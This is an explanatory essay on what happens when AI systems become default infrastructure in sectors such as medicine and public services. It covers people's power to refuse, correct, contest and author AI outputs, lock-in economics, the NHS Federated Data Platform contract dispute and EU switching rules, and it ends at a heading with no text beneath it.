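# Human oversight, contestability and refusal when AI becomes default infrastructure

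## What it means for AI to become the default in a sector

An AI system becomes the default in a sector when work runs through it unless someone makes an effort to avoid it. If other systems and routines also come to depend on it, it is default infrastructure, like mains electricity. Employers use AI to sort CVs, banks use it to score loan applicants, and doctors use it to draft consultation records. People once did all of these jobs without the software and often still could, but a default changes how much effort that takes and who has to make it.

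The people affected may keep or lose four powers: to refuse the system, to correct what it produces, to contest its decisions and to write what goes out in their name. *Human oversight* is the usual term for the arrangements that let people monitor a system and correct, override or stop it. The term fits correction best, and fits less well the patient who would rather the software stayed off or the doctor who signs twenty notes a day and writes none of them.

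### What makes something infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder (1996) argue in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* that nothing is infrastructure on its own; it becomes infrastructure in relation to what particular people are doing. They thought it misleading to picture infrastructure, as people usually do, as a layer like pipes or rails on which other things run. The water supply is infrastructure to someone cooking dinner, but to a plumber it is the job itself. The internet does not support a blind person's communication without a Braille terminal. In a 1999 article, which Thompson (2026) summarises, Star made the same point with stairs, which most people climb without thinking but which block a wheelchair user.

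Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure. It sits inside other structures and technologies. It is *transparent*, meaning that people do not have to reassemble it for each task. It reaches beyond a single event or site. Newcomers learn it as they join a group, while established members take it for granted. It shapes working habits and is shaped by them, as when generations of typists learned the QWERTY keyboard and computers inherited its limitations. It connects to other tools through standards. It is built on an installed base, the equipment already in place, and inherits that base's strengths and weaknesses. Optical fibre, for example, runs along old railway lines. People notice infrastructure mainly when it fails, such as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

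Most of this applies to AI with little adjustment. A hospital's AI system may arrive inside the patient-record software the hospital already runs, and a doctor who trains after its arrival will learn it as simply the way notes get done. A system is "transparent" in Star and Ruhleder's sense when its users have stopped looking at it, whereas in AI policy the word means nearly the opposite, openness to inspection.

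The last property fits AI least well. Everyone notices a blackout, and in Thompson's example, customers realize during a banking outage how much they depend on digital payments. But an AI system can fail without breaking down. If it puts the wrong dose in a fluent, well-formatted note, the bill still goes out and the next doctor still reads the note, so people may never have the interruption that would normally make them notice their dependence.

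People can like a system without it becoming infrastructure. Star and Ruhleder developed their account of infrastructure while studying the Worm Community System, software meant to link some 1,400 biologists who worked on the same nematode. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system but had not signed on. Many turned instead to the early World Wide Web and similar tools, and the software never became the community's central resource. The reverse can presumably happen too, with a whole profession depending on a system that few of its members much like.

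Calling an AI system infrastructure also implies a view about who should make decisions. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis based on work with residents of Montréal, Mushkani (2026) argues that cities that treat AI systems as neutral tools leave important planning choices to market incentives, vendor defaults or technical convenience. Mushkani writes about streets and public space, but a hospital that accepts a supplier's default settings is in much the same position.

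### Tool, default, bundle and mandate

People say they "use AI" in at least four different situations, and what they can refuse depends a good deal on the situation. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's commentary on AI in medicine, describes several kinds of AI use in care that can serve as examples.

A doctor who asks an AI search tool about current treatment recommendations can use the answer or ignore it. The tool is optional, because the clinic runs as it did before if the doctor never opens it.

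An *ambient scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. If it starts automatically at every appointment but has a switch to turn it off, it is a default that people can decline. To decline it, they have to know the switch exists and then use it.

A third system flags patients who are likely to deteriorate or need readmission and shows the flag in the electronic health record. According to federal data that Ashoo cites, 71% of US hospitals reported in 2024 that they had predictive AI integrated into their records. If the software has no way to hide the flag, the prediction is a bundled feature. Doctors who use the record also get the prediction, though nobody has ordered them to act on it.

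An AI system is mandatory when somebody with authority requires people to use it, as when a hospital tells its radiologists to read scans in the order an AI model sets. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often describe chatbot adoption as a choice, while organisational and market pressures, including institutional mandates, increasingly make chatbot use normal. The argument is about a trend, and the paper doesn't estimate how many employers have issued such mandates.

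The same software can belong to different categories for different people. The scribe with an off switch is a default for the doctor, but it is effectively mandatory for a patient who does not know that it is running. Star and Ruhleder make the same point with their example of the cook and the plumber. A claim that a system is optional should therefore specify for whom.

Even a working off switch may be of little use once the alternatives to a system have disappeared. In the 1970s, the social critic Ivan Illich used the term *radical monopoly* for a situation in which one kind of product crowds out every other way of meeting a need, including ways that involve no product. A competitor can break an ordinary monopoly, in which a single firm controls the supply, but a second car maker would not break a radical monopoly of cars. Once a city has spread out to suit drivers, walking to work stops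 being practical, even if no one has banned it.

The same could happen to notes that doctors write themselves. A dozen firms might compete to sell AI scribes while hospitals shorten appointments on the assumption that nobody types, lay off their typists, and get used to billing from very detailed records. Any doctor could still turn the scribe off, but would then be writing notes until nine in the evening. Competition would not help, since all the firms sell the same kind of product. Radical monopoly is in this respect broader than *lock-in*, where leaving a particular system is so expensive or difficult that people stay with one they would not choose afresh.

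### Four roles and four powers

In a hypothetical hospital group, an AI system listens to every consultation and writes the note unless someone stops it. The draft appears in the patient's record, where the doctor reads and signs it. The text then informs the bill, the referral letter and what the next doctor learns about the patient. The doctor can switch the system off for a visit, and a patient who knows about it can ask the doctor to do so.

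The company that builds the system is the *provider*. The hospital group, which uses the system in its own work, is the *deployer*. European law uses both terms. The doctor is the *reviewer*, the person in the deploying organisation whose job includes checking the output. The patient is the *decision subject*, the term for anyone about whom a system produces a decision, a score or a record. One person can hold two of these roles. If the hospital group also used the notes to rate its staff, the doctor would be a decision subject as well.

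*Refusal* means declining to use the system, or to be handled by it, while keeping access to the service or the job. A patient who can avoid the scribe only by finding another hospital does not have this power. (AI researchers also say "refusal" when a chatbot turns down a request, which is a different matter.)

*Correction* happens when a reviewer notices that an output is wrong and changes it before it takes effect. Being able to edit an output therefore doesn't help a doctor who overlooks the mistake.

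*Contestability* is the ability of people subject to a decision, individually or as a group, to challenge the decision or the system behind it and have the result changed. A complaints procedure that produces only apologies does not meet this definition.

*Authorship* means deciding what an output says and being able to give one's own reasons for it. Even careful approval of a good draft falls short of authorship.

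Someone can have any one of human oversight, contestability and refusal without the others. A patient whose insurer runs every claim through an AI model may be able to contest a decision, with a full right of appeal to an attentive person, but have no way to refuse the model's use on a claim. A hospital patient may be in the opposite position, free to refuse an AI scribe today but unable to remove an error it put in their record last year.

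A conscientious doctor in the hospital group might catch every false statement in every draft, and so have full power to correct the notes, without ever writing one. The software still chooses what each note covers. If it omits a remark the doctor would have thought important, the omission is easy to miss because there is nothing on the page to correct. By contrast, an official whose office requires staff to open every letter in a drafting tool can't refuse the tool, but is still an author if staff can delete the draft and start again.

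Deployers can easily offer one power, such as oversight, as proof of another, such as refusal. Saying that a doctor can always edit an AI-drafted note is a reasonable answer to a worry about correction, but it gives the patient no way to keep the system off or to have a mistake removed from the record once the doctor has signed.

### How common AI already is in medical care

The hospital group is invented, but the example is close to reality. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a headline figure of 81%. The accompanying press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, describes this as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

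Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 72% named at least one of 17 AI uses that they had brought into their practice. Another 9% were unsure which AI uses their practice offered, which is interesting in itself, and the American Medical Association added them to the 72% under the label "any awareness or use". The 2023 questionnaire had no answer for the unsure, so the fair comparison is between 38% in 2023 and 72% in the later survey. The share nearly doubled, which is still a steep rise, although the list of uses also grew between the surveys.

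Summaries of medical research were the most common use, at 39%. For uses closer to the hypothetical hospital group's, 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Among physicians who thought AI documentation relevant to their work, 61% had it or expected to have it by the end of 2026. AI-written notes are therefore common in American medicine, but they are not the norm and are far from a radical monopoly. The figures are also self-reported, and the question (which uses do you "currently incorporate into your practice"?) does not distinguish a tool that a doctor chose from a default that the doctor never turned off.

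*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. In the survey, 16% said that, to the best of their knowledge, a doctor or other healthcare provider had used AI in their care, 37% said that none had, and 46% were not sure.

The two surveys define AI use differently, so subtracting 16 percent from 81 percent does not give the share of patients who are unaware that AI is used in their care. The physicians reported on their practice as a whole, while Pew asked people about their own care. A doctor who reads an AI summary of new research therefore counts as a user, even though no patient would see the summary or think of it as part of their treatment. Ashoo, who compares the two surveys, accepts that they are not directly comparable but takes the gap as a signal that AI is widely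 used and few patients know it.

Patients can refuse AI only if they know it is being used, and Pew's figures suggest that many do not. Nearly half of adults could not tell whether AI had played any part in their care, and people with postgraduate degrees were about as likely to be unsure as people with no more than a high school education. Yam and colleagues also found that 72% thought patients should be told when AI takes notes during an appointment. Some 53% felt that they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with things as they were.

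### The European rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These duties include human oversight and, for some deployers, an impact assessment before use. Some high-risk systems are safety components of regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Others serve listed sensitive purposes, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV-sorting and credit scoring as examples. A program that drafts consultation notes does not obviously belong in either group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

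The rules do not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that makes a CV-sorting system its default in 2026 can therefore keep using the same design after December 2027 without the high-risk rules applying to it.

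## Why a default becomes hard to leave

An employer that makes a CV-sorting system its default in 2026 may well still be using it in 2032. It may keep the system because the system is good, or it may much prefer a different one but be deterred by the cost of moving. The second situation is called lock-in. The cost of moving is the *switching cost*, which includes time, data and skill as well as money.

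Suppose the current system is worth 100 to the employer, a rival is worth 120, and moving would cost 30. The employer stays, although it would pick the rival if it were choosing for the first time. If moving cost only 10, it would leave. If the rival were worth 90, the employer would stay whatever the cost of moving, because it already had the better system. An outsider who sees only that the employer has stayed can't tell lock-in from satisfaction, so high usage figures are poor evidence of either.

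Habit also keeps people using a default, but it is easy to break. A doctor who has never looked for the off switch on an AI scribe may use it the day a colleague points it out. A contract can bind an organisation for years, but it ends on a known date. If the organisation wants to leave after that date and still can't, the obstacle is something other than the contract.

### Arthur's model of adoption

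The economist Brian Arthur showed how a series of individually sensible choices can leave a whole market stuck with one technology. In the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), people arrive one at a time in random order and each choose once between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Everyone also benefits when more people have already chosen the same technology, because a widely used product attracts more add-ons and more people who know how to use it.

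If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, an R-type gets a_R + r·n_A from choosing A and b_R + r·n_B from choosing B. Here a_R and b_R are what each technology is worth to an R-type when nobody else uses it, and r is the gain from each earlier adopter. Since R-types prefer A, a_R is larger than b_R. They will nevertheless choose B once its lead is big enough:

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R)/r

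With a preference gap of 2 and a gain of 0.1 per adopter, an R-type is indifferent when B leads by 20 adopters and chooses B when it leads by 21. S-types already prefer B, so from that point everyone chooses B and its lead can only grow. If the early adopters had arrived in a different order, A could have won in the same way.

Until one side's lead crosses a threshold, it rises and falls like the score in a coin-tossing game. If S-types have an equally strong preference for B, it takes 441 adopters on average (21 squared) for one side to get 21 ahead. Doubling the gain per adopter to 0.2 halves the threshold to 10, so a lead of 11 is enough, which takes 121 adopters on average. The more people benefit from using what others use, the sooner the market locks in to one option.

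Reversing the outcome also gets more expensive over time. When B leads by 100, an R-type gets 8 more from B than from A, so anyone trying to revive A would have to pay each R-type at least 8 to choose it. At a lead of 200, the minimum payment rises to 18.

This process does not guarantee that the better technology wins. In another of the article's examples, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. With more than thirty adopters, B would be the better technology, but no one ever adopts it because A looks better to each new adopter.

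The model leaves out some things that matter for AI. In the model, nobody owns A or B, so nobody sells below cost to build an early lead, as an AI provider might. People also choose for themselves, whereas a hospital's management chooses an AI scribe on behalf of its doctors and patients. A hospital group can therefore cross a threshold of 20 with a single decision to sign up forty clinics.

### When the alternative is a human service

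Now let B be a human service, the staffed counter at a benefits office, and let A be an AI agent that the office introduces on its website. Everyone starts at the counter. As people move to the website, the agent gets better, and the counter gets worse because the office shortens its hours and experienced clerks leave.

Suppose someone initially values the counter 2 more than the agent. If the agent gains 0.1 for each person who moves and the counter doesn't change, that person will switch after 20 others have gone. If the counter also loses 0.1 for each departure, the gap closes twice as fast and the person switches after 10. If the agent doesn't improve at all, the counter's decline alone makes the person switch after 20.

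The person in this example has the same preferences as before, but their options have changed. The office's records would show people moving voluntarily to the website, which a manager could reasonably read as a growing preference for AI.

These numbers are only illustrative, and a human service doesn't have to get worse as people leave it. The counter might improve at first because the queue is shorter, but it gets worse if the office responds by cutting staff. If the office kept the counter fully staffed, people could still see a person, but the office would spend more per visitor every year and have to defend that to whoever sets its budget.

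### What ties an organisation to an AI system

*Data formats* make switching harder even when a provider lets customers export everything. A hospital can usually take the text of its notes elsewhere, but it may have more trouble taking the links between a note, the diagnosis codes derived from it and the doctor's edits, because the old provider stored those links in its own structure.

*Integrations* are the connections between systems. A replacement for the hypothetical hospital group's scribe might write equally good notes but put the medication list in a field that the billing software doesn't read. AI coding tools make such connections quicker to rebuild, but somebody still has to test them on a working hospital's records.

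A default also becomes hard to leave because staff get used to it. Those who have worked with a system for years know its quirks, and they need some retraining to move to a similar product. Going back to working without AI is harder if newer staff never learned the older method and reviewers have lost practice at it.

*Closed fallback services* mainly make this second kind of exit harder. A hospital group without typists can still replace one AI scribe with another, but it can't stop using AI scribes next month, because recruiting typists takes time and going back to longer appointments means seeing fewer patients.

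Contracts make leaving harder through notice periods, minimum terms and discounts for buying several products together. They also determine who owns the settings and workflows that customers and suppliers build together, so an organisation may own all its data but not the rules that made the data useful.

The newest source of lock-in is *tuning prompts and agents to one model*. A prompt is a written instruction to a model, and developers often reword it many times until a particular model behaves reliably. Another model may respond differently to the same words. The problem grows with agents, which carry out many steps in a row. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time, compared with about 54% if each step succeeds 97% of the time. A rival model that is almost as good on single steps can therefore be much worse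 in an existing workflow, at least until developers rework the prompts. A company that has *fine-tuned* a provider's model, meaning trained it further on the company's own examples, usually can't take the fine-tuned model to another provider.

### How often organisations switch AI providers

There is some evidence that companies seldom switch AI providers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 11% had switched, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had done neither.

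However, the same report estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% by mid-2025. It would not have fallen so fast if every customer were strongly locked in. Some of the shift probably came from new projects and from businesses using several providers at once. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 37% of surveyed companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. It also reported that switching was getting harder as companies built agents.

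Switching a simple application to another AI provider can be very easy. Google and Anthropic both accept requests written in OpenAI's format, so a developer can try a rival by changing a few lines of code. Most of the work is checking that the results are still good enough.

The 11% figure may reflect satisfaction, since a company that gets a better model from its existing provider every few months has little reason to leave. All of this evidence also concerns switching from one AI model to another, whereas a person who wants to refuse AI cares most about being able to stop using it altogether.

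### Collingridge's dilemma

Leaving gets harder with time, but it is also hard to know early on whether to leave. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, other technologies and institutions have adjusted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

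In a hospital group's first year with an AI scribe, management could drop it with a month's notice, but no one would yet know whether its notes tend to omit something important. Six years later a researcher might establish that they do. By then the typists would be gone and the billing department would rely on the notes, so the scribe would be harder to drop.

A pilot can reveal only the harms that appear on a small scale. Suppose one employer tests a CV-sorting system and finds that it wrongly rejects a few good candidates. Those candidates can apply elsewhere. If every large employer in the sector later buys the same system, the same few people may be rejected by all of them, and no single employer's pilot could have revealed that harm.

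Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, identify path dependency, where early choices narrow later ones, as one way AI's integration into infrastructure amplifies environmental harm. They recommend requiring standardised assessments of systemic risk before large-scale deployment. These assessments would take place while change was still easy, but on Collingridge's account assessors also know least at that stage. Schön and colleagues themselves describe these risks as emergent and hard to quantify.

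The dilemma is easy to overstate. Some harms are foreseeable. Psychologists had documented automation bias, the tendency to accept automated outputs too readily, long before hospitals bought AI scribes. Governments have also removed entrenched technologies such as leaded petrol, although it took them decades. There is usually a period when people know something about a technology's effects and can still act before it becomes entrenched. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, which lengthens that period.

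### How common is harmful lock-in?

Arthur's model shows that an inferior technology can win, but not how often this happens. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that it hardly ever does. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) disputes the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985, Paul David had argued that QWERTY was inferior to the layout August Dvorak patented in 1936, and that it survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought the machines.

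Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was weak. Much of it came from a wartime US Navy trial in which Dvorak was probably involved. In a more careful government study in 1956, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on the Dvorak keyboard. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten typists who had stayed with QWERTY, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

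In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argue that lock-in is damaging only when people stay with an inferior technology even though they could have known of a better one and switching would have been worth the cost. An outcome doesn't qualify just because history influenced it, or because people regret a choice they made with the best information they had. They argue that proven cases are rare, partly because the owner of a better product can make money by helping people switch to it. Some AI providers do this by accepting requests in a competitor's format.

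But their test is very hard for any example to pass. The employer with a system worth 100, a rival worth 120 and a switching cost of 30 is right to stay, so by this standard nothing has gone wrong. Yet the employer is 20 worse off than if it had bought the rival at the start, and the original system's designer may have helped make the switching cost so high. Historians also can't easily show how good a technology that lost early would have become, because it never got developed.

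Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about keyboards is convincing, and it gives good reason to doubt that businesses will stay stuck for long with a plainly worse AI model. The argument is weaker where one person chooses the system and another has to live with it. A rival scribe company can't win over a patient who wants an appointment without AI, because patients don't choose the scribe. Lock-in to even an excellent system can also remove the power to refuse it, and a test of economic efficiency leaves out that loss unless somebody puts a price on it.

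### England's NHS Federated Data Platform

The best-documented recent dispute over lock-in in a health service concerns England's NHS Federated Data Platform. The government recently had to decide whether it could leave the platform, which involves shared data, integrations, staff skills and a contract. Because the platform is not an AI model, the dispute offers little evidence about prompts or agents.

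*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that the platform sits above a hospital's existing databases and gives staff a single view of them. A hospital might use it to see which patients need surgery and which operating theatres are free. Each participating NHS trust, which runs hospitals or other services, has its own version. So does each integrated care board, which plans and buys services for an area.

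NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a consortium led by the US company Palantir. The contract began in March 2024. NHS England's *Contract explainer* gives its length as three years, with an option to extend by two years and then by one year twice, up to March 2031. The full seven years could cost up to £330 million.

The end of the first three years of Palantir's NHS contract, in March 2027, became known as the break clause. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), taken in June, committee member Ben Coleman MP objected to the name, pointing out that the contract would end unless the government chose to extend it. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England official responsible for the platform, agreed that the contract had extension options but said that officials had to give Palantir 90 days' notice if they were *not* extending it. They therefore had until December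 2026 to give notice.

#### How far the platform had spread

The then health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, told the committee that by June 2026, 139 trusts were live on the platform and 170 had signed up, along with 35 of the 36 integrated care boards. Whether the government met its target depends on which trusts the target covered. In February, Merron (2026) said in *NHS Trusts* that the target was 85% of all NHS trusts by March. Bhayat told the committee that it covered only the 134 acute trusts, which provide physical health care in hospitals, and that 117 of them (87%) were using the platform by the end of March. Another MP, Danny Beales, put the total number of providers at 205, and the 139 trusts live in June are 68% of that.

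It was just as unclear whether trusts could refuse the platform. In January 2026 a health minister said in a written answer that it was not "formally mandated" (Ahmed, 2026, *NHS England*). In April the minister cited national planning guidance under which all providers and boards were expected to join the platform and start using its core products by 2028/29 (Ahmed, 2026, *NHS*). Beales asked officials whether the guidance used the word "could" or "should". Bhayat confirmed that the word was "should", but said NHS England had since told trusts that they could keep local tools if those were better. Martin Wrigley, an MP attending from another committee, thought trusts had no real option.

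Trusts that have signed up to the platform may depend on it to different degrees, because they use different tools on it. Those that had the most basic tools before are probably the most at risk of being unable to leave. Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, told the committee that trusts and boards that had relied on spreadsheets were benefiting from the platform. When the chair, Layla Moran, asked whether they were also the most at risk of being unable to leave, Hennessy agreed. Greater Manchester's hospitals had adopted the platform, but its care board had not. The board had built its own system from separate parts, any of which it could replace.

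#### The safeguards and their limits

NHS England argued that it had avoided lock-in, citing features of the contract and the software. The commitment to Palantir comes in stages. The platform does not replace the patient record, and organisations can export data from it at any time. The contract sets terms for moving to another supplier, and other companies can offer applications through a "Solution Exchange". NHS England also owns what it commissioned, including the *canonical data model*, a common way of describing things such as dates, patients and beds. Palantir keeps its rights in Foundry, the existing product that the platform runs on.

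Hennessy praised the common data model as a critical step, but compared the platform to a bank vault where customers build things with the bank's tools. In this comparison, customers who switch banks take their belongings but leave some of the tools behind. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the committee that it should get warranties that the model contained none of the supplier's intellectual property. He also doubted that a competitor could yet use the Solution Exchange to challenge one of the platform's existing applications. Wrigley, who had read the contract, said it left "know-how" entirely with Palantir.

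NHS England also lists in-house skills as a safeguard. But Bhayat acknowledged to the committee that the NHS was cutting staff at NHS England and the care boards, and that there would be fewer digital staff. Even a good exit clause is of limited use if an organisation has let go the staff who could carry out the exit.

#### The decision to stay until 2029

Two parliamentary committees urged the government to leave Palantir. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), published on 3 June, urged ministers to use the break clause and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier. It argued that lock-in was not inevitable. The health committee followed with a letter, which UK Parliament's *Federated Data Platform* (2026) dates to 9 July. The letter called for an alternative by the following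 spring, in the interest of public confidence, according to the Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*.

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS data platform contract would continue for two more years. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*, reports that a new tender will start in the second half of 2027, take about 18 months and emphasise open standards. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid being locked into any single technology. He did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

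### Lock-in or a prudent transition?

The case for the extension is reasonable. Hospitals use the platform to schedule operations and discharge patients, and the NHS has run vaccination programmes on it. Bhayat told the committee that getting from the business case to a supplier took more than 15 months the first time, although procurement law has since changed. Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer for the health department and NHS England, said that changing supplier could take one to three years, during which the NHS would have to stop developing the platform. Ministers who decided to leave only in November 2026 could not responsibly have replaced the platform by March.

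The decision came late even though the contract's dates had been public for years. At the June hearing Coleman asked repeatedly whether a new supplier could be in place by March 2027 if the government decided against an extension, and Bhayat could not yet say. Thompson said that officials could work out the risks of a transition only after deciding to leave, running a tender and choosing a winner. On that approach, ministers always have to weigh a familiar arrangement against one whose risks have not been assessed, and it would be surprising if many chose to leave.

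The March deadline was also less strict than it looked. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, published shortly before the decision, Hegarty (2026) pointed to a clause that obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. Hegarty works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the company's role in the NHS. The Financial Times had reported that a government review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months, and Hegarty replied that nobody needed to. If the contract had ended in March 2027, support could have continued until March 2029, when the extension also ends. The NHS would have had about as long to replace Palantir, but it would have been committed to leaving.

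In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026), the campaigner says the outcome looks "disturbingly like" the lock-in that Foxglove had warned about. That goes a little further than the evidence. Lock-in requires that the government would not choose the platform again, and in June Gill said she was happy with how the NHS was using it. The government has also left Palantir before, and Gill cited the Homes for Ukraine contract as an example. Still, if the Financial Times report was right, the difficulty of replacing the platform was an important reason for staying, and Frith's description of a bridge suggests that ministers would like to move away from it. This looks like short-term lock-in, due largely to late planning, and an earlier tender might have prevented it.

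Whether it becomes long-term depends on the next two years. If the tender starts after September 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish after the extension expires, and no hospital will have moved to the new system by then. The government could then use the contract's remaining one-year options. Under the planning guidance, every provider and board is expected to be on the platform by 2028/29, the financial year in which the extension ends. Gill agreed in June to look at the guidance again. Unless ministers change it, the NHS will be finishing its move onto the platform as it prepares to choose a new supplier.

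The platform is also an unusually clear example of Collingridge's dilemma. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the committee that nobody could yet be sure of the platform's benefits, because no evaluation had compared them with what would have happened without it. Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, but the final report is due in 2029, more than two years after the decision it might have informed and probably too late to shape the new tender.

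### Laws that make switching easier

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, aims to make it easier to switch providers. It covers "data processing services", which include cloud computing and much software that customers use over the internet, and can include hosted AI systems. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

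Providers may currently charge customers no more than a switch costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 the Act bans switching charges but still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for custom-made services and smaller providers under older contracts.

The Act deals well with data formats and exit fees. A company could use it to recover its documents and the outputs a model had produced, but the right to export excludes the provider's intellectual property and trade secrets, so the company could not take the model itself. It would still have to rework its prompts for another model and retrain its staff. The Act protects customers in the EU, so it does not help English hospitals.

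In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. Under its memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, contracts should include terms on clear licences, transparent prices and the transfer of data, models and knowledge. The memo applied to tenders issued, and existing contracts renewed or extended, from 180 days after its publication, but exempted national security systems. It does not bind state hospitals, city governments or private employers, though they can copy its terms.

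## Refusing to use an AI system or to be judged by one

The EU's Data Act makes it easier for a hospital to leave its AI scribe provider, but it doesn't give patients a similar way to opt out of having a scribe at their appointments. Patients who don't want one need to be able to refuse it.

People have the power to refuse to use an AI system, or to be judged by one, only if they know the system is in use, have an adequate alternative and face no penalty for declining. An adequate alternative meets the same need about as well and about as soon. Penalties include a higher price, a longer wait and a reputation for being difficult.

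Kobi Leins, an Australian expert on AI governance, knew that a medical specialist wanted to use an AI scribe and declined it because of concerns about data protection. Williams (2025) reports in *Kobi refused a doctor's AI. She was told to go elsewhere* that she was told to find another practitioner. In computer etiquette's *opting out of ai note-taker tools in a medical context* (2026), an anonymous blogger describes refusing such a tool at the start of an online appointment. The clinician remarked that nobody had refused before, took a minute to work out another way of keeping notes, and carried on. All three conditions held in this case, although the clinician had plainly not planned for a refusal.

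Being asked for consent is different from being able to refuse, though the two are easily confused. A clinic can ask patients for permission without having anything to offer those who withhold it, and a signed form doesn't show what would have happened if the patient had said no.

Opting out of data collection is narrower than refusal. A patient can stop a company from training its models on her records, but the company's software may still score her risk of readmission. Lack of access also differs from refusal, since someone without an internet connection can't choose whether to use a benefits office's chatbot. A chatbot's refusal of a user's request is a separate subject.

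### Patients, workers, organisations and communities

In *Legibility, answerability, and refusal*, an editorial on Canada's AI strategy, Lubin and Beny (2026) propose testing whether a person can decline "and still live", meaning without giving up a place in ordinary life. They complain that much of what passes for consent is for show, since it takes an afternoon to leave a system that people can join with one click.

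For *decision subjects*, the test has to cover all of a person's options together. A tenant who objects to one landlord's AI screening can apply to another landlord, so each system looks optional when examined separately. But if every landlord in the city screens applicants with AI, the tenant can avoid AI screening only by not renting.

Workers who refuse to use AI may put the income they live on at risk. An employer can set targets that assume everyone uses an AI drafting tool, so those who decline will miss them even if nobody is punished for refusing. Unions can sometimes obtain a right to refuse that individual employees couldn't. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios, for example, bars companies from requiring writers to use AI software.

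Organisations can refuse too, if they have the means. Greater Manchester's care board could stay off the NHS data platform because it had its own system. But an organisation that refuses also decides for the people inside it. If a hospital bans AI scribes, its doctors can't use them.

*Communities* matter here because some systems affect people whatever they do individually. If the police use software to predict where crimes will happen, one resident can't opt out for the whole street. Lubin and Beny argue that for many communities consent is a collective and continuing relation, a view they find most clearly in Indigenous data governance. They also argue that no individual can waive, with a click, what belongs to a people. San Francisco refused collectively in 2019, when it banned its own city departments from using facial recognition. The weakness of collective refusal is that it also binds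 members who want the system, and the editorial offers no method for settling such disagreements.

### The argument for a right to refuse

Many people would like to be able to refuse AI. Whether they have a right to, which other people would then have to respect and pay for, is harder to establish. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend such a right in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020). They give three reasons for letting patients withdraw from AI diagnosis and planning:

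1. Physicians help patients to form their own preferences and values and to act on them, and AI could weaken that role.
2. AI systems can be biased and opaque.
3. Patients can have rational concerns about how AI in health care will affect society.

These are reasons for wanting to refuse, but they support a right to refuse only if they outweigh the cost of providing care without AI.

The law professor Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about decisions by the state, considers four possible grounds for a general right to have a human decide: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and harm to third parties. Huq concludes that none of them justifies such a right.

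#### Values

The argument from patients' values is persuasive for some uses of AI but not others. Choosing a treatment for late-stage cancer means weighing months of life against side effects, and a patient may reasonably want to work through that choice with a person. Whether a wrist is broken has very little to do with anyone's values. A doctor can also discuss values after reading an AI system's suggestions, so the argument supports a right to talk with a doctor more directly than a right to keep AI out of the diagnosis.

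#### Bias and opacity

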